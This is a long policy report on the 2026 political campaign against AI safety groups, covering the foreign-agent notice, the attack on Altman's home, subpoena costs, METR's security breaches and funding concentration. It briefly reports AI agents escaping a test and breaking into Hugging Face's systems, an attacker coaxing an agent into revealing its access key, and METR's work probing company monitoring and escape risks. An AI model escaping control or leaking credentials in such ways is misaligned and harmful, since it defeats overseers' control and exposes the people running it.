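The political campaign against AI safety has consisted mostly of speeches, social media posts and articles that present the field as one network run by effective altruists. Investors and commentators had argued this for years before President Trump's administration took it up in September 2026. That month Trump also hinted at prosecuting opponents of AI, and the Justice Department issued a notice about foreign agents that some people took as a threat to critics. Some complaints about AI safety groups were fair questions about money and independence, but others were attacks on people for their politics, their acquaintances or a stranger's alleged crime.

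### Before September 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. That June Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm later backed Leading the Future, responded to such warnings in an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI would do enormous good, that fear of it had become a cult, and that the experts warning about it were "paid to be doomers".

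In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding a fellowship that placed AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. This was a legitimate story, because the public has an interest in who pays the people who help write laws. A month later, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned within five days. Two of the directors had ties to effective altruism, and some of Altman's supporters blamed the movement for his dismissal.

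In 2025 the venture capitalist David Sacks became Trump's adviser on AI, giving the argument a supporter in the White House. That October he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would hurt start-ups. Anthropic answered that SB 53, the California bill it had supported, exempted smaller companies. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Sacks has also said organisations linked to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which pushes for rules that could weaken the United States against its competitors. Whether regulation would slow American companies is a fair subject for debate, but the label also implies that people who warn about AI are selling fear, so a listener can dismiss the warning without examining it.

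### The statements of September 2026

The administration was responding to a security incident and a series of public warnings that summer. In July OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed that experimental AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. About 1,300 employees of American AI companies then signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. In early September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with humanity's survival. Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also issued warnings.

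On September 14 Trump told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax". On social media he grouped fears of AI with his own impeachments. *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes other posts from that day, including one in which Trump described "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", said that only China was happy about it, and told "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers" to beware. On September 19 he wrote that his administration would be "looking for BAD" and could do so with the existing criminal and civil justice system.

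Pentagon officials attacked effective altruism by name. The department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military.

Forlini (2026) suggests in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that opponents of regulation were using a culture war to discredit public anxiety about AI before it could lead to legislation. The administration said it opposed the safety movement because the movement would make America fall behind China. Officials may have had both motives. Effective altruists were a convenient target. In a 2024 survey of the movement that Forlini cites, 70% of respondents leaned left,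 and most were young, white and male. Some members have argued for open borders.

Conservative outlets published several reports within a week of Trump's first remarks:

- On September 15 Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reported for Fox News that critics saw a coordinated "doomerism" campaign behind the push for AI regulation, and that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion effort on AI.
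- On September 17 Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported for the Washington Examiner that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warn about AI.
- On September 18 the HotAir columnist Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, linked the company to the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried was effective altruism's most famous supporter until his conviction for fraud.
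- On September 21 Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety to what it called the "censorship industry". Mike Benz, whose blog posts started the campaign against the Election Integrity Partnership, founded the group.

The timing does not prove that anyone coordinated these reports with the government. Officials and editors were reacting to the same news, and no internal documents like the tobacco industry's have become public.

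### Which complaints had substance?

Most of the complaints are easy to sort by asking whether they concern a group's work and independence or merely the people in it.

| Complaint | Who made it | What kind of criticism? |
|---|---|---|
| Slower development would let China overtake the United States | Trump administration | Substantive; a disagreement about policy |
| Investors in AI companies also support the groups that assess them | Foundation for Freedom Online | Substantive, if the funding claims are accurate |
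| "Independent" groups have backing from Anthropic's allies | Crozier | Substantive, on the same condition |
| METR's chief executive has argued for open borders | Foundation for Freedom Online | Personal; it has no bearing on how METR tests models |
| Bankman-Fried is Anthropic's "godfather" | Strom | Mostly guilt by association |
| Opponents of AI belong to a treasonous conspiracy | Trump | Personal attack, with a threat |

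The two complaints about money deserve an answer even though the people making them are hostile. Anthropic could gain from rules that its competitors find harder to meet, so a group that campaigns for such rules should disclose any ties to the company. An evaluator can respond by publishing the names of its donors and the terms on which it works.

Foundation for Freedom Online argues that people who once policed speech on social media are now moving into AI. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2023 joined a committee advising OpenAI on grants for public participation in setting AI rules. In 2021 he had sent Facebook's Oversight Board a list of options for handling Trump's account, including a seven-day delay before posts appeared. The group calls this lobbying for censorship, though it also describes the options as alternatives to simply restoring or banning the account. Anyone may criticise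 his public proposal, but one adviser to one grant programme is poor evidence about a field in which many people test models or study how they work.

Bankman-Fried's company FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing in 2022, but that doesn't make Anthropic responsible for his fraud. Scribner notes that many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to effective altruism, although neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. Open Philanthropy also reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. If old money from the movement discredits Anthropic, it also discredits OpenAI, whose president helped fund Leading the Future.

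*The Stanford Review*, a conservative student newspaper, published the most detailed accusation in October. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to exploit the Hugging Face breach, the open letter and Coxon's resignation. Wang reported that two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, had given the letter organisational support, which nobody seems to have hidden. He also pointed out that two members of Congress who introduced AI bills soon after the breach had taken donations from Anthropic, which voters may reasonably want to know.

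Much of Wang's other evidence is guilt by association. He traces Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through old jobs, political donations and a conference talk from 2016. One had worked for a charity that received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation, but joined it in 2024, more than a year after FTX collapsed. These connections show that people who worry about AI know one another and work together, not that anyone planned the crisis, which began when OpenAI's own agents escaped from a test.

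Some critics had technical expertise. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) objected to news stories that presented Coxon as a programmer who had suddenly become afraid of AI. He said Coxon had feared advanced AI for years before working at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that an organised group had helped plan the publicity. Coxon had written that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt", and Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt. If Goertzel is right about the history, the news stories were misleading. But organised publicity is normal in politics, and getting help with it doesn't make Coxon wrong about the danger.

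Critics on the left have different objections. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (The New Republic, 2026), Gyauch-Lewis argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced effective altruism because it justified their wealth and the oligarchy they wanted to build. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres argue that people trying to build human-level AI use the language of safety to avoid accountability for harm their systems already do. They also trace the ideas behind this work to twentieth-century eugenics. The complaint about accountability is substantive, and companies can answer it by showing what they do about present harms. The history of an idea is weaker evidence against the people who hold it now, since most of them may have come to it another way.

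Gyauch-Lewis is as hostile to the Trump administration as to effective altruism, so AI safety groups would be mistaken to treat all criticism of the movement as part of the president's campaign.

### The foreign agent notice

On September 16, two days after Trump's first posts, the Justice Department published a notice about two laws on foreign agents. Congress passed one of them, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), in 1938 to expose foreign propaganda. People who do political work in the United States as agents of a "foreign principal" must register and disclose the relationship, unless an exemption applies. Caplin & Drysdale's *Your Guide to Foreign Agents Registration Act Rules* explains that foreign principals include foreign organisations as well as foreign governments and political parties.

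The other law, Section 951, makes it a crime to act in the United States as the agent of a foreign government without first notifying the attorney general. Prosecutors generally use it against conduct that resembles spying, according to *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

Both laws apply only to people who act as someone else's agent. Under FARA, this generally means acting at a foreign principal's order or request, or under its direction or control. A researcher who wants to slow AI development doesn't become a Chinese agent just because the Chinese government might like the result. A foreign donation alone doesn't make an American charity an agent, though a charity that lobbied Congress at the donor's request might have to register.

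The department acknowledged the First Amendment in the notice but promised to hold violators to account. It said the laws helped stop foreign governments from using "undisclosed agents" and "covert funding" to influence public debate, and warned that both citizens and foreigners could face prosecution. Klippenstein reports that the notice covered "any public activity", including "public demonstrations", and describes it as a demand that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals notify the government. He leaves out the requirement that the person be an agent, which is clear in the passage Wiley Rein quotes.

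The department's notice did not name any protest or mention AI critics, as Klippenstein acknowledges. Because Trump had just accused AI critics of helping China, Klippenstein infers that they were the target. Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *The First Amendment belongs to the people, not to the U.S. government* (2026) instead called the notice an attempt to silence opponents of the war on Iran and the blockade of Cuba. Nobody outside the department can tell which reading is right, or whether officials had any particular group in mind.

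Recent enforcement gives AI safety groups some reassurance. In February 2025 the attorney general limited criminal cases under FARA to conduct resembling espionage, according to Caplin & Drysdale. Prosecutors cited that policy when they asked a court to drop foreign agent charges against a member of Congress. Unless the Justice Department changes the policy, it is unlikely to bring criminal charges against a group that publishes research or lobbies openly. Civil enforcement is still possible. Wiley Rein's lawyers thought the notice might signal more civil and criminal cases, and *What's Behind the Justice Department's FARA Announcement?* (Aaron and Hickey, 2026), a podcast on national security law, called the announcement "unusual". Even if prosecutors never contact it, a small organisation with foreign staff or donors might pay for legal advice or avoid a protest.

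### The letters about Chinese influence

Klippenstein also describes congressional requests to the executive branch about Chinese influence over opposition to data centres. In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department to investigate "foreign influence efforts targeting the buildout of American AI infrastructure". Days earlier, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing.

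Cotton's main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai. Cotton alleged that nonprofits in Singham's network had spent years producing material against American AI infrastructure, and that the Chinese government was their "ultimate paymaster". Singham told *The New York Times* in 2023 that he did not take instructions from any government. Cotton complained that the department had not charged any organisation in the network under FARA.

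Members of Congress made similar requests about other causes before the dispute over AI. *Congressional Spotlight on FARA* (2026), also from Wiley Rein, describes a hearing where witnesses called for stronger enforcement against nonprofits because of Chinese influence. A bill introduced in 2025 would require some tax-exempt groups to register if they take money from a "foreign country of concern".

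Foreign governments do run influence operations, so the requests were not unreasonable. But even if Singham's groups published everything Cotton described, that would not show that they caused the opposition to data centres. Residents have their own reasons to object, such as higher electricity bills. The two letters, as Klippenstein describes them, also did not accuse AI safety researchers of anything. Trump grouped them with opponents of data centres when he posted that people who say AI will destroy the world, "and that Data Centers are bad for your neighborhood", are revolutionaries for an evil cause.

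### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Altman was unharmed, and police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. According to the federal complaint, after the attack he walked to OpenAI's headquarters and told security staff that he intended to burn the building and kill anyone inside. Investigators said he was carrying kerosene and a list of names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. They also found online writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

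*A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that months earlier Moreno-Gama had apparently suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

Some commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of advanced AI, condemned the attack and described his connection to the group in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). He had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one that they found ambiguous. He had no role in the organisation and had attended none of its events.

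PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, which the group says is routine after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. PauseAI has an interest in playing down the connection, but police can check most of its account, and it volunteered the awkward detail about the deleted messages.

PauseAI complained that a handful of commentators had also used the attack to portray the wider AI safety movement as dangerous or extremist. Heartland made the same kind of argument with its Unabomber billboard. As with the shooting at the CDC, the suspect's writings can help explain why he chose his target, but they do not show who convinced him to attack it.

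Critics can still reasonably ask whether warnings of extinction make violence more likely. A person who believes that a company is about to kill everyone, and that governments will not stop it, may think an attack is justified. PauseAI answers that frightened people need a peaceful way to act, and that isolated individuals are more dangerous than members of a moderated group. Lubrano, who is outside the movement and studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, similarly warns that treating peaceful critics as a security threat could strengthen the most radical people. The British crackdown on animal rights extremism offers some support for this, because it drove some activists to worse crimes.

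### The physical danger to researchers

Executives can afford guards, so people who want to attack the AI industry may turn to researchers, who often work on open campuses and speak at conferences with published dates and little security. Kaczynski and animal rights extremists attacked individual scientists, and Mexican extremists began attacking nanotechnology and computing researchers in 2011.

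Local officials can be targets too. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 rounds into the house of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson had recently supported a data centre in his district.

The same AI safety researchers could be attacked by people who fear AI and by people who believe that critics of AI are traitors. An attacker who fears AI may not distinguish the people who test a company's models from the people who build them. The victims in April were an executive and a politician, so the danger to researchers is an inference from older campaigns. Those campaigns can help identify vulnerable people, but they don't show how likely an attack is.

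### Polls, elections and Trump's later remarks

Public concern about AI was high after the September attacks. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and suggests that hostility to AI had grown since the administration began its campaign. But a single poll can't show a trend, and the Hugging Face breach and the industry's own warnings would have worried people anyway.

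The poll also asked about AI, while officials were mainly attacking the people who warn about it, and someone can both fear AI and distrust effective altruists. In Barnes and colleagues' experiments, accusations about money made people less likely to believe claims that were unfamiliar to them, but by September 2026 many Americans already had a firm opinion about AI.

In November Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly while groups favouring safety had done well. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, has taken money from AI safety funders, so readers may want to treat that comparison with some caution.

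Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the industry lost nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Trump's talk of a conspiracy that pleased only China evidently did not persuade most voters in those places. But opponents there had been strong enough to get a measure on the ballot, and they cited electricity bills, water and pollution more than any danger to humanity. The results are therefore weak evidence of support for AI safety research.

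Trump's own tone became milder. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reported that in early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. That month he also discussed "joint guardrails" with China's president, Xi Jinping. But Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quoted him telling foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". He may have been responding to voters, to the talks with China or to new advice about the technology. No public evidence shows that the attacks on effective altruism influenced him either way.

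## How vulnerable are small AI safety organisations?

Small AI safety organisations are most exposed to legal costs and to attacks on individual employees. Most rely on private donors, so Congress can't defund them as easily as it defunded firearm research. But evaluators need the cooperation of the companies they assess, a weakness that few of the scientists targeted in earlier campaigns had.

### Sizes and budgets

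Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's only employee, once said the group had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, enough for about a year, according to Manifund's *Tyler Johnston*. Research groups are larger. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* budgets $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff in 2026. LawAI, which does legal research on AI, grew from 20 to 28 core staff in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

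In late 2026, METR named 25 technical and seven operations staff on its website, as well as its leaders and policy staff. It spent $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's summary of its tax return, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Redwood Research spent $2.9 million that year, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*.

University groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, are harder to measure because their money passes through the university's accounts.

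| Organisation | Size | Do records laws apply? | Who would pay for a lawyer? | Does it need access from AI companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | 1 employee; income under $75,000 in 2024 | No | Donors or volunteer lawyers | No |
| Encode | 3 full-time employees in 2025 | No | Donors or volunteer lawyers | No |
| Redwood Research | Spent $2.9 million in 2024 | No | Its own reserves | For some work |
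| METR | At least 32 staff; spent $8.2 million in 2024 | No | Its own reserves | Yes |
| Berkeley centre | Part of a large public university | Yes | Usually the university | For some work |

The university group has lawyers, campus police and some tenured staff, which helped the misinformation researchers at the University of Washington. But it also has to answer public records requests, and its university may have federal grants to protect.

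### What outsiders can already read

Private nonprofits don't have to answer records requests, but the public bodies they write to often do. METR advises the European AI Office and works with the UK's AI Security Institute. A critic could ask either body for its emails with METR, though it might withhold confidential parts.

Most American charities also file a public tax return each year, called Form 990. Those with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets can file a shorter version, and those with revenue under $50,000 only have to confirm that they still exist. METR's return for 2024 gives the pay of eleven named people. Redwood's returns list its directors and show that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, was on the board until August 2024. This information helps people check for conflicts of interest, but it is just as useful to anyone who wants to allege a conspiracy.

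The public copy of a charity's tax return normally leaves out its donors' names, but some groups publish them anyway. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, so Epoch AI has answered a fair question about its funding before a hostile critic asks it.

A subpoena can reach what these records leave out, including donor lists, drafts, private messages and work conversations on personal phones. In a federal lawsuit, an outsider who receives a subpoena for documents can object in writing, usually within 14 days. The side that wants the documents must then ask a judge to order their release, and the judge has to protect the outsider from significant expense. Courts also give some constitutional protection to a group's membership lists and internal campaign discussions. These rules help explain how Encode could refuse to hand anything over. They help much less against a congressional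 committee, because judges rarely interfere with a subpoena from Congress.

### Lobbying limits and insurance

American charities may lobby only within limits, so an opponent can file a complaint alleging that a charity has exceeded them. By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial" part of a charity's work, which is a vague standard. A charity can instead choose a fixed limit based on its spending, which lets it use 20% of the first $500,000 for lobbying and smaller shares of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. Only a quarter of this allowance can go on urging the public to contact legislators.

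Under the fixed limit, a charity that spends $75,000 a year could use up to $15,000 for lobbying, and one with Redwood's 2024 spending could use up to roughly $296,000. Balanced research and testimony that a committee has requested in writing don't count towards the limit. Most research groups are therefore unlikely to reach it, though a group that exists mainly to pass laws might. Charities may not support or oppose candidates at all.

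Liability insurance doesn't necessarily cover the cost of responding to a subpoena in somebody else's lawsuit, because many policies pay only when somebody makes a claim against the policyholder. This applies both to general policies, which pay for injuries, property damage and sometimes defamation claims, and to directors' and officers' insurance, which pays to defend leaders accused of mismanagement. Some insurers sell subpoena cover as an extra.

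Insurers also usually exclude disputes that have already begun, so a group has to buy cover before it needs it. Johnston tried to buy cover after the subpoena, and Futurism reported that he blamed news coverage of the subpoena for the refusals he received.

### An illustration: one subpoena, five employees

A hypothetical group with five employees receives a subpoena for all its messages about an AI company, its funders and a state bill. If the group spends as much per employee as Forethought does, its annual budget is about $1.6 million, and an hour of staff time costs about $176.

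The example takes its lawyer's rate from the adjusted Laffey matrix, a table that some judges in Washington, D.C., consult when they award legal fees. The rate for a lawyer with four to seven years' experience was $581 an hour in the year to May 2025. The hours in the example are assumptions.

In the cheaper version, the lawyer objects, negotiates and persuades the company to accept a short written answer. In the more expensive version, the group has to search everything and finds 10,000 messages that might be relevant. The lawyer then reads 50 an hour to remove those that are privileged or irrelevant.

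| | Object and narrow the demand | Search and hand over documents |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 60 hours | 250 hours |
| Cost of staff time | $10,560 | $44,000 |
| Lawyer's time | 40 hours | 240 hours |
| Lawyer's bill | $23,240 | $139,440 |
| Total | $33,800 | $183,440 |
| Share of annual budget | 2% | 12% |

The first bill is consistent with the Encode general counsel's estimate of how much free lawyers saved the group. Before any court hearing, the second would take more than a week of each employee's time and cost the group about half of what it spends on one employee in a year.

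Many groups are much poorer than Forethought. If the organisation with five employees had a budget of $500,000, the lawyer's bill alone would take 5% of it in the cheaper scenario and 28% in the more expensive one. A cheaper reviewer or better search software would reduce these figures, while arguing the dispute before a judge would increase them. A group with a free lawyer would still lose the staff time.

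### METR's two security incidents

METR suffered two attacks on its computer systems in the first half of 2026. Neither is known to have been political harassment. The evidence suggests the attackers wanted free or privileged use of AI models. The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026) noted that nobody had attributed the attacks to a known group.

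According to METR (2026), the first incident began in March on a researcher's own rented server, where the researcher was running AI agents through an app that an AI had largely written. The app was supposed to require a login, but a fault switched off the login without warning and left the app open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked an agent for its access key, the code that lets a program use a company's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of credits on publicly available models.

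The model's developer had given METR the credits, so METR lost no money, but it also had no bill that might have alerted it and no spending limit on the key. Its staff were used to enormous usage and strange error messages from their own evaluations, so they took some time to realise that this activity was not theirs.

In May somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The attackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff deceptive messages. They seemed to want money and perhaps access to the most advanced models. METR shut down almost all its public services while it investigated.

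During the same period, METR had accidentally let the public query one of its databases. A bug could have exposed unpublished results, and somebody had mistakenly put sensitive material from AI companies in that database. The attackers tried this route in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug. METR paid a reward to the independent security researcher who did.

METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal ones and added spending alerts. It also limits what any one employee can reveal. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, with code names for unreleased models at the most restricted level.

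A smaller group has fewer secrets, but it has no one whose job is to protect them. A break-in at the Midas Project could have exposed its confidential sources, just as a subpoena could have. A political attacker would look for the same weaknesses as a thief, such as a forgotten server or a poorly secured login.

### Posts, homes and visas

Many AI safety researchers have argued for years on public forums under their own names. An opponent can search their posts for an embarrassing joke or an unpopular opinion. Foundation for Freedom Online did this with the immigration views of METR's chief executive. A large company can leave the response to its press office, but in a group of five, the person under attack may also have to answer the press.

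Groups without an office often use the founder's home address, and many American states publish the address a nonprofit gives when it registers. Hostile readers can also draw strange conclusions from property records. OpenAI suspected a link between Elon Musk and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity partly because a company with "Tesla" in its name owned the house where the coalition's chair lived, The Decoder reported, but the homeowners were an elderly couple.

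An attack that closes a small group could force some of its noncitizen staff to leave the United States, so they have more to lose than their colleagues. Many foreign researchers there have visas that depend on their job, and those with the common H-1B visa usually have no more than 60 days to find another sponsor if they lose that job. The State Department's suspended visa policy also gave noncitizens in neighbouring fields a reason to say less in public, though it did not mention AI safety.

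Evidence about the strain on staff is thin. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* reports that a record 29 of the public interest groups the fund supports asked for €5,000 grants for training and wellbeing. The fund takes this as a sign of how hard the groups' work has become, but only one request in five was about individual wellbeing.

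A more alarming account comes from *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, an anonymous guide on the Effective Altruism Forum that reports a threat from the leader of an AI company. The guide does not name the company, and there appears to be no outside confirmation. According to the guide, large law firms refused the case because an executive had apparently consulted each of them first, which gave them a conflict of interest. These conflicts may have a more innocent explanation, since large firms have many technology clients.

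The guide puts the price of professional bodyguards in the "lower four figures" for 24 hours. At $2,000 a day, a month of protection would cost $60,000, most of what the Midas Project took in during 2024. A large employer could pay this for one threatened researcher, but a small group would have to ask its donors for the money, move the person somewhere else or accept the risk.

### Access to the companies' models

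Outsiders can test a public AI model much as any customer would. An evaluator needs the developer's permission to test a model before release or to read the reasoning it produces before it answers. In a comment on the 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an employee of SecureBio, a biosecurity group, said the group wanted to test models for biological risks before release, but that each company could decide whether to let it. Access has improved since then, though not for everyone. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that organisations without a relationship with the companies often cannot get full access. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not explain what that means.

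METR has been unusually open about what it gives up for access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it examined how AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. The companies let METR use their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they monitored them. They had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier agreements. But METR also accepted several limits:

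- A company could withdraw before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not tell the public.
- Companies could remove or anonymise private information, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the missing material mattered a great deal to its conclusions.
- METR objected to removals only when it had a fairly strong reason.
- It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main findings.

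Any careful researcher would drop a weak claim that adds little. Letting a company withdraw silently is more troubling, because readers of a report on four companies would not know if a fifth had withdrawn. METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that it changed one to please a company.

A company could punish an evaluator without a lawsuit or a smear, by no longer sharing new models and saying that its staff were busy. Outsiders could not tell retaliation from an ordinary business decision. METR would also lose free computing. The stolen credits alone were worth about 7% of its 2024 spending.

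So far METR has kept its access to AI companies while publishing criticism of them. In October 2026 it called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Two days later, according to METR's *Updates*, it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, in which a METR employee and a Redwood employee found several new weaknesses. METR works with several competing companies, which makes it harder for any one of them to silence it. A new evaluator with access to only one company would not have this protection.

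### Sources of strength

Private money is the clearest advantage these groups have over the scientists whom Congress defunded. METR has many donors, and it does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, nearly nine times what it spent in 2024. Epoch AI received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October. But donors can change their minds, and several groups share the same large funder.

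Savings can carry a group through a bad year. Redwood's income fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,000 in 2024, but it ended 2024 with $6.5 million, enough for about two more years at its 2024 rate of spending. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety nonprofit, spent $6.5 million in 2024 and took in $1.5 million, but had assets of $16.5 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The Midas Project had no comparable savings.

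AI safety researchers can also find other work more easily than most academics. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* says that people from the research institute's training programmes went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. Ryan Greenblatt, whose chats with OpenAI employees featured in the dispute over those employees' dismissal, has moved from Redwood to METR.

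Being able to change jobs easily protects researchers more than it protects their organisations. A researcher who can get another job next month has less reason to fear a hostile article, but also less reason to stay at a group under attack. Those who move to AI companies may keep doing safety work but lose the freedom to criticise their new employer.

Allies inside the companies make it harder to cut evaluators off. An Anthropic employee proposed the exercise in which a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring systems. Such employees can vouch for an outside group when a colleague wants to end the relationship, though the dismissals at OpenAI may make them more careful in how they do it.

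Politicians in both parties also listen to AI safety groups. In September 2026 Semafor reported growing agreement behind the scenes on a bipartisan Senate bill. That month Senator Bernie Sanders invited senators from both parties to a private briefing whose announced speakers included Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Two weeks later METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the breach at Hugging Face. Misinformation researchers had few Republican defenders by the time Jim Jordan subpoenaed them. AI safety groups still have some, but could lose them if the public comes to associate the whole field with one party.

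## How vulnerable are the funders of AI safety?

One couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, probably supplies about half of the private funding for AI safety. They have kept giving through years of hostile coverage, but a fall in AI share prices, a federal investigation or a change of mind could affect the funding of many groups at once. Donors who got rich from AI companies are about to give the field much more money, but this won't make it more independent of the industry.

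### Who pays

Coefficient Giving chooses grants, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays for most of them. In the year to June 2024 the foundation paid out $377 million and had $7.9 billion in assets, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. Much of its money goes to causes other than AI. Coefficient and Good Ventures promised $4.5 billion over three years to global health programmes (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*), several times the $1 billion that Coefficient was reportedly considering for AI.

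The other main sources are smaller or harder to measure:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Its 2025 round came to about $34 million, most of it for AI.
- The Future of Life Institute makes grants as well as campaigning. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it coins worth about $665 million at the time.
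- The British government started what is now the AI Security Institute with £100 million in 2023. In 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for outside researchers, with Anthropic among the backers.
- The Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures offered about $10 million in autumn 2026 for work on countries other than the United States and China, according to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*.

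The largest funder's share of private AI safety giving can only be estimated, because nobody publishes a complete total. In 2024, the year with the most usable figures, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient) made roughly $64 million in AI safety grants. Rough estimates of all private giving to the field that year run from $110 million to $130 million, which puts its share between 49% and 58%.

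Good Ventures' other spending sets a rough ceiling on the couple's share. OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* puts the foundation's giving for international development at $203 million in 2024, which leaves $174 million of the $377 million for everything else, including farm animal welfare and preventing pandemics. Even if all of that had gone to AI safety, the couple's share would have been between 70% and 80%. The two figures cover different twelve-month periods, and the couple also gives through other channels, so this is only a check on the first estimate.

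The 2024 share may already be out of date. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a $36 million grant from Coefficient to Redwood Research. The grant is more than half of what Open Philanthropy gave the whole field in 2024, and would cover about 12 years of Redwood's spending at its 2024 rate. But METR raised $71 million from donors in six months of 2026, so funding from other sources is growing quickly too.

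### New donors with AI shares

Olson (2026) writes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create the world's largest charitable organisations. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares.

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve, and said its board could add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. At the $1.75 trillion valuation the Associated Press reported after the first day of trading, 5% would be worth about $87 billion. Anthropic said it would not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

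Independent safety groups may receive little of this money. Anthropic does its safety research inside the company, and its main example of a possible use for the fund was helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. METR's rules would require it to refuse Anthropic's money.

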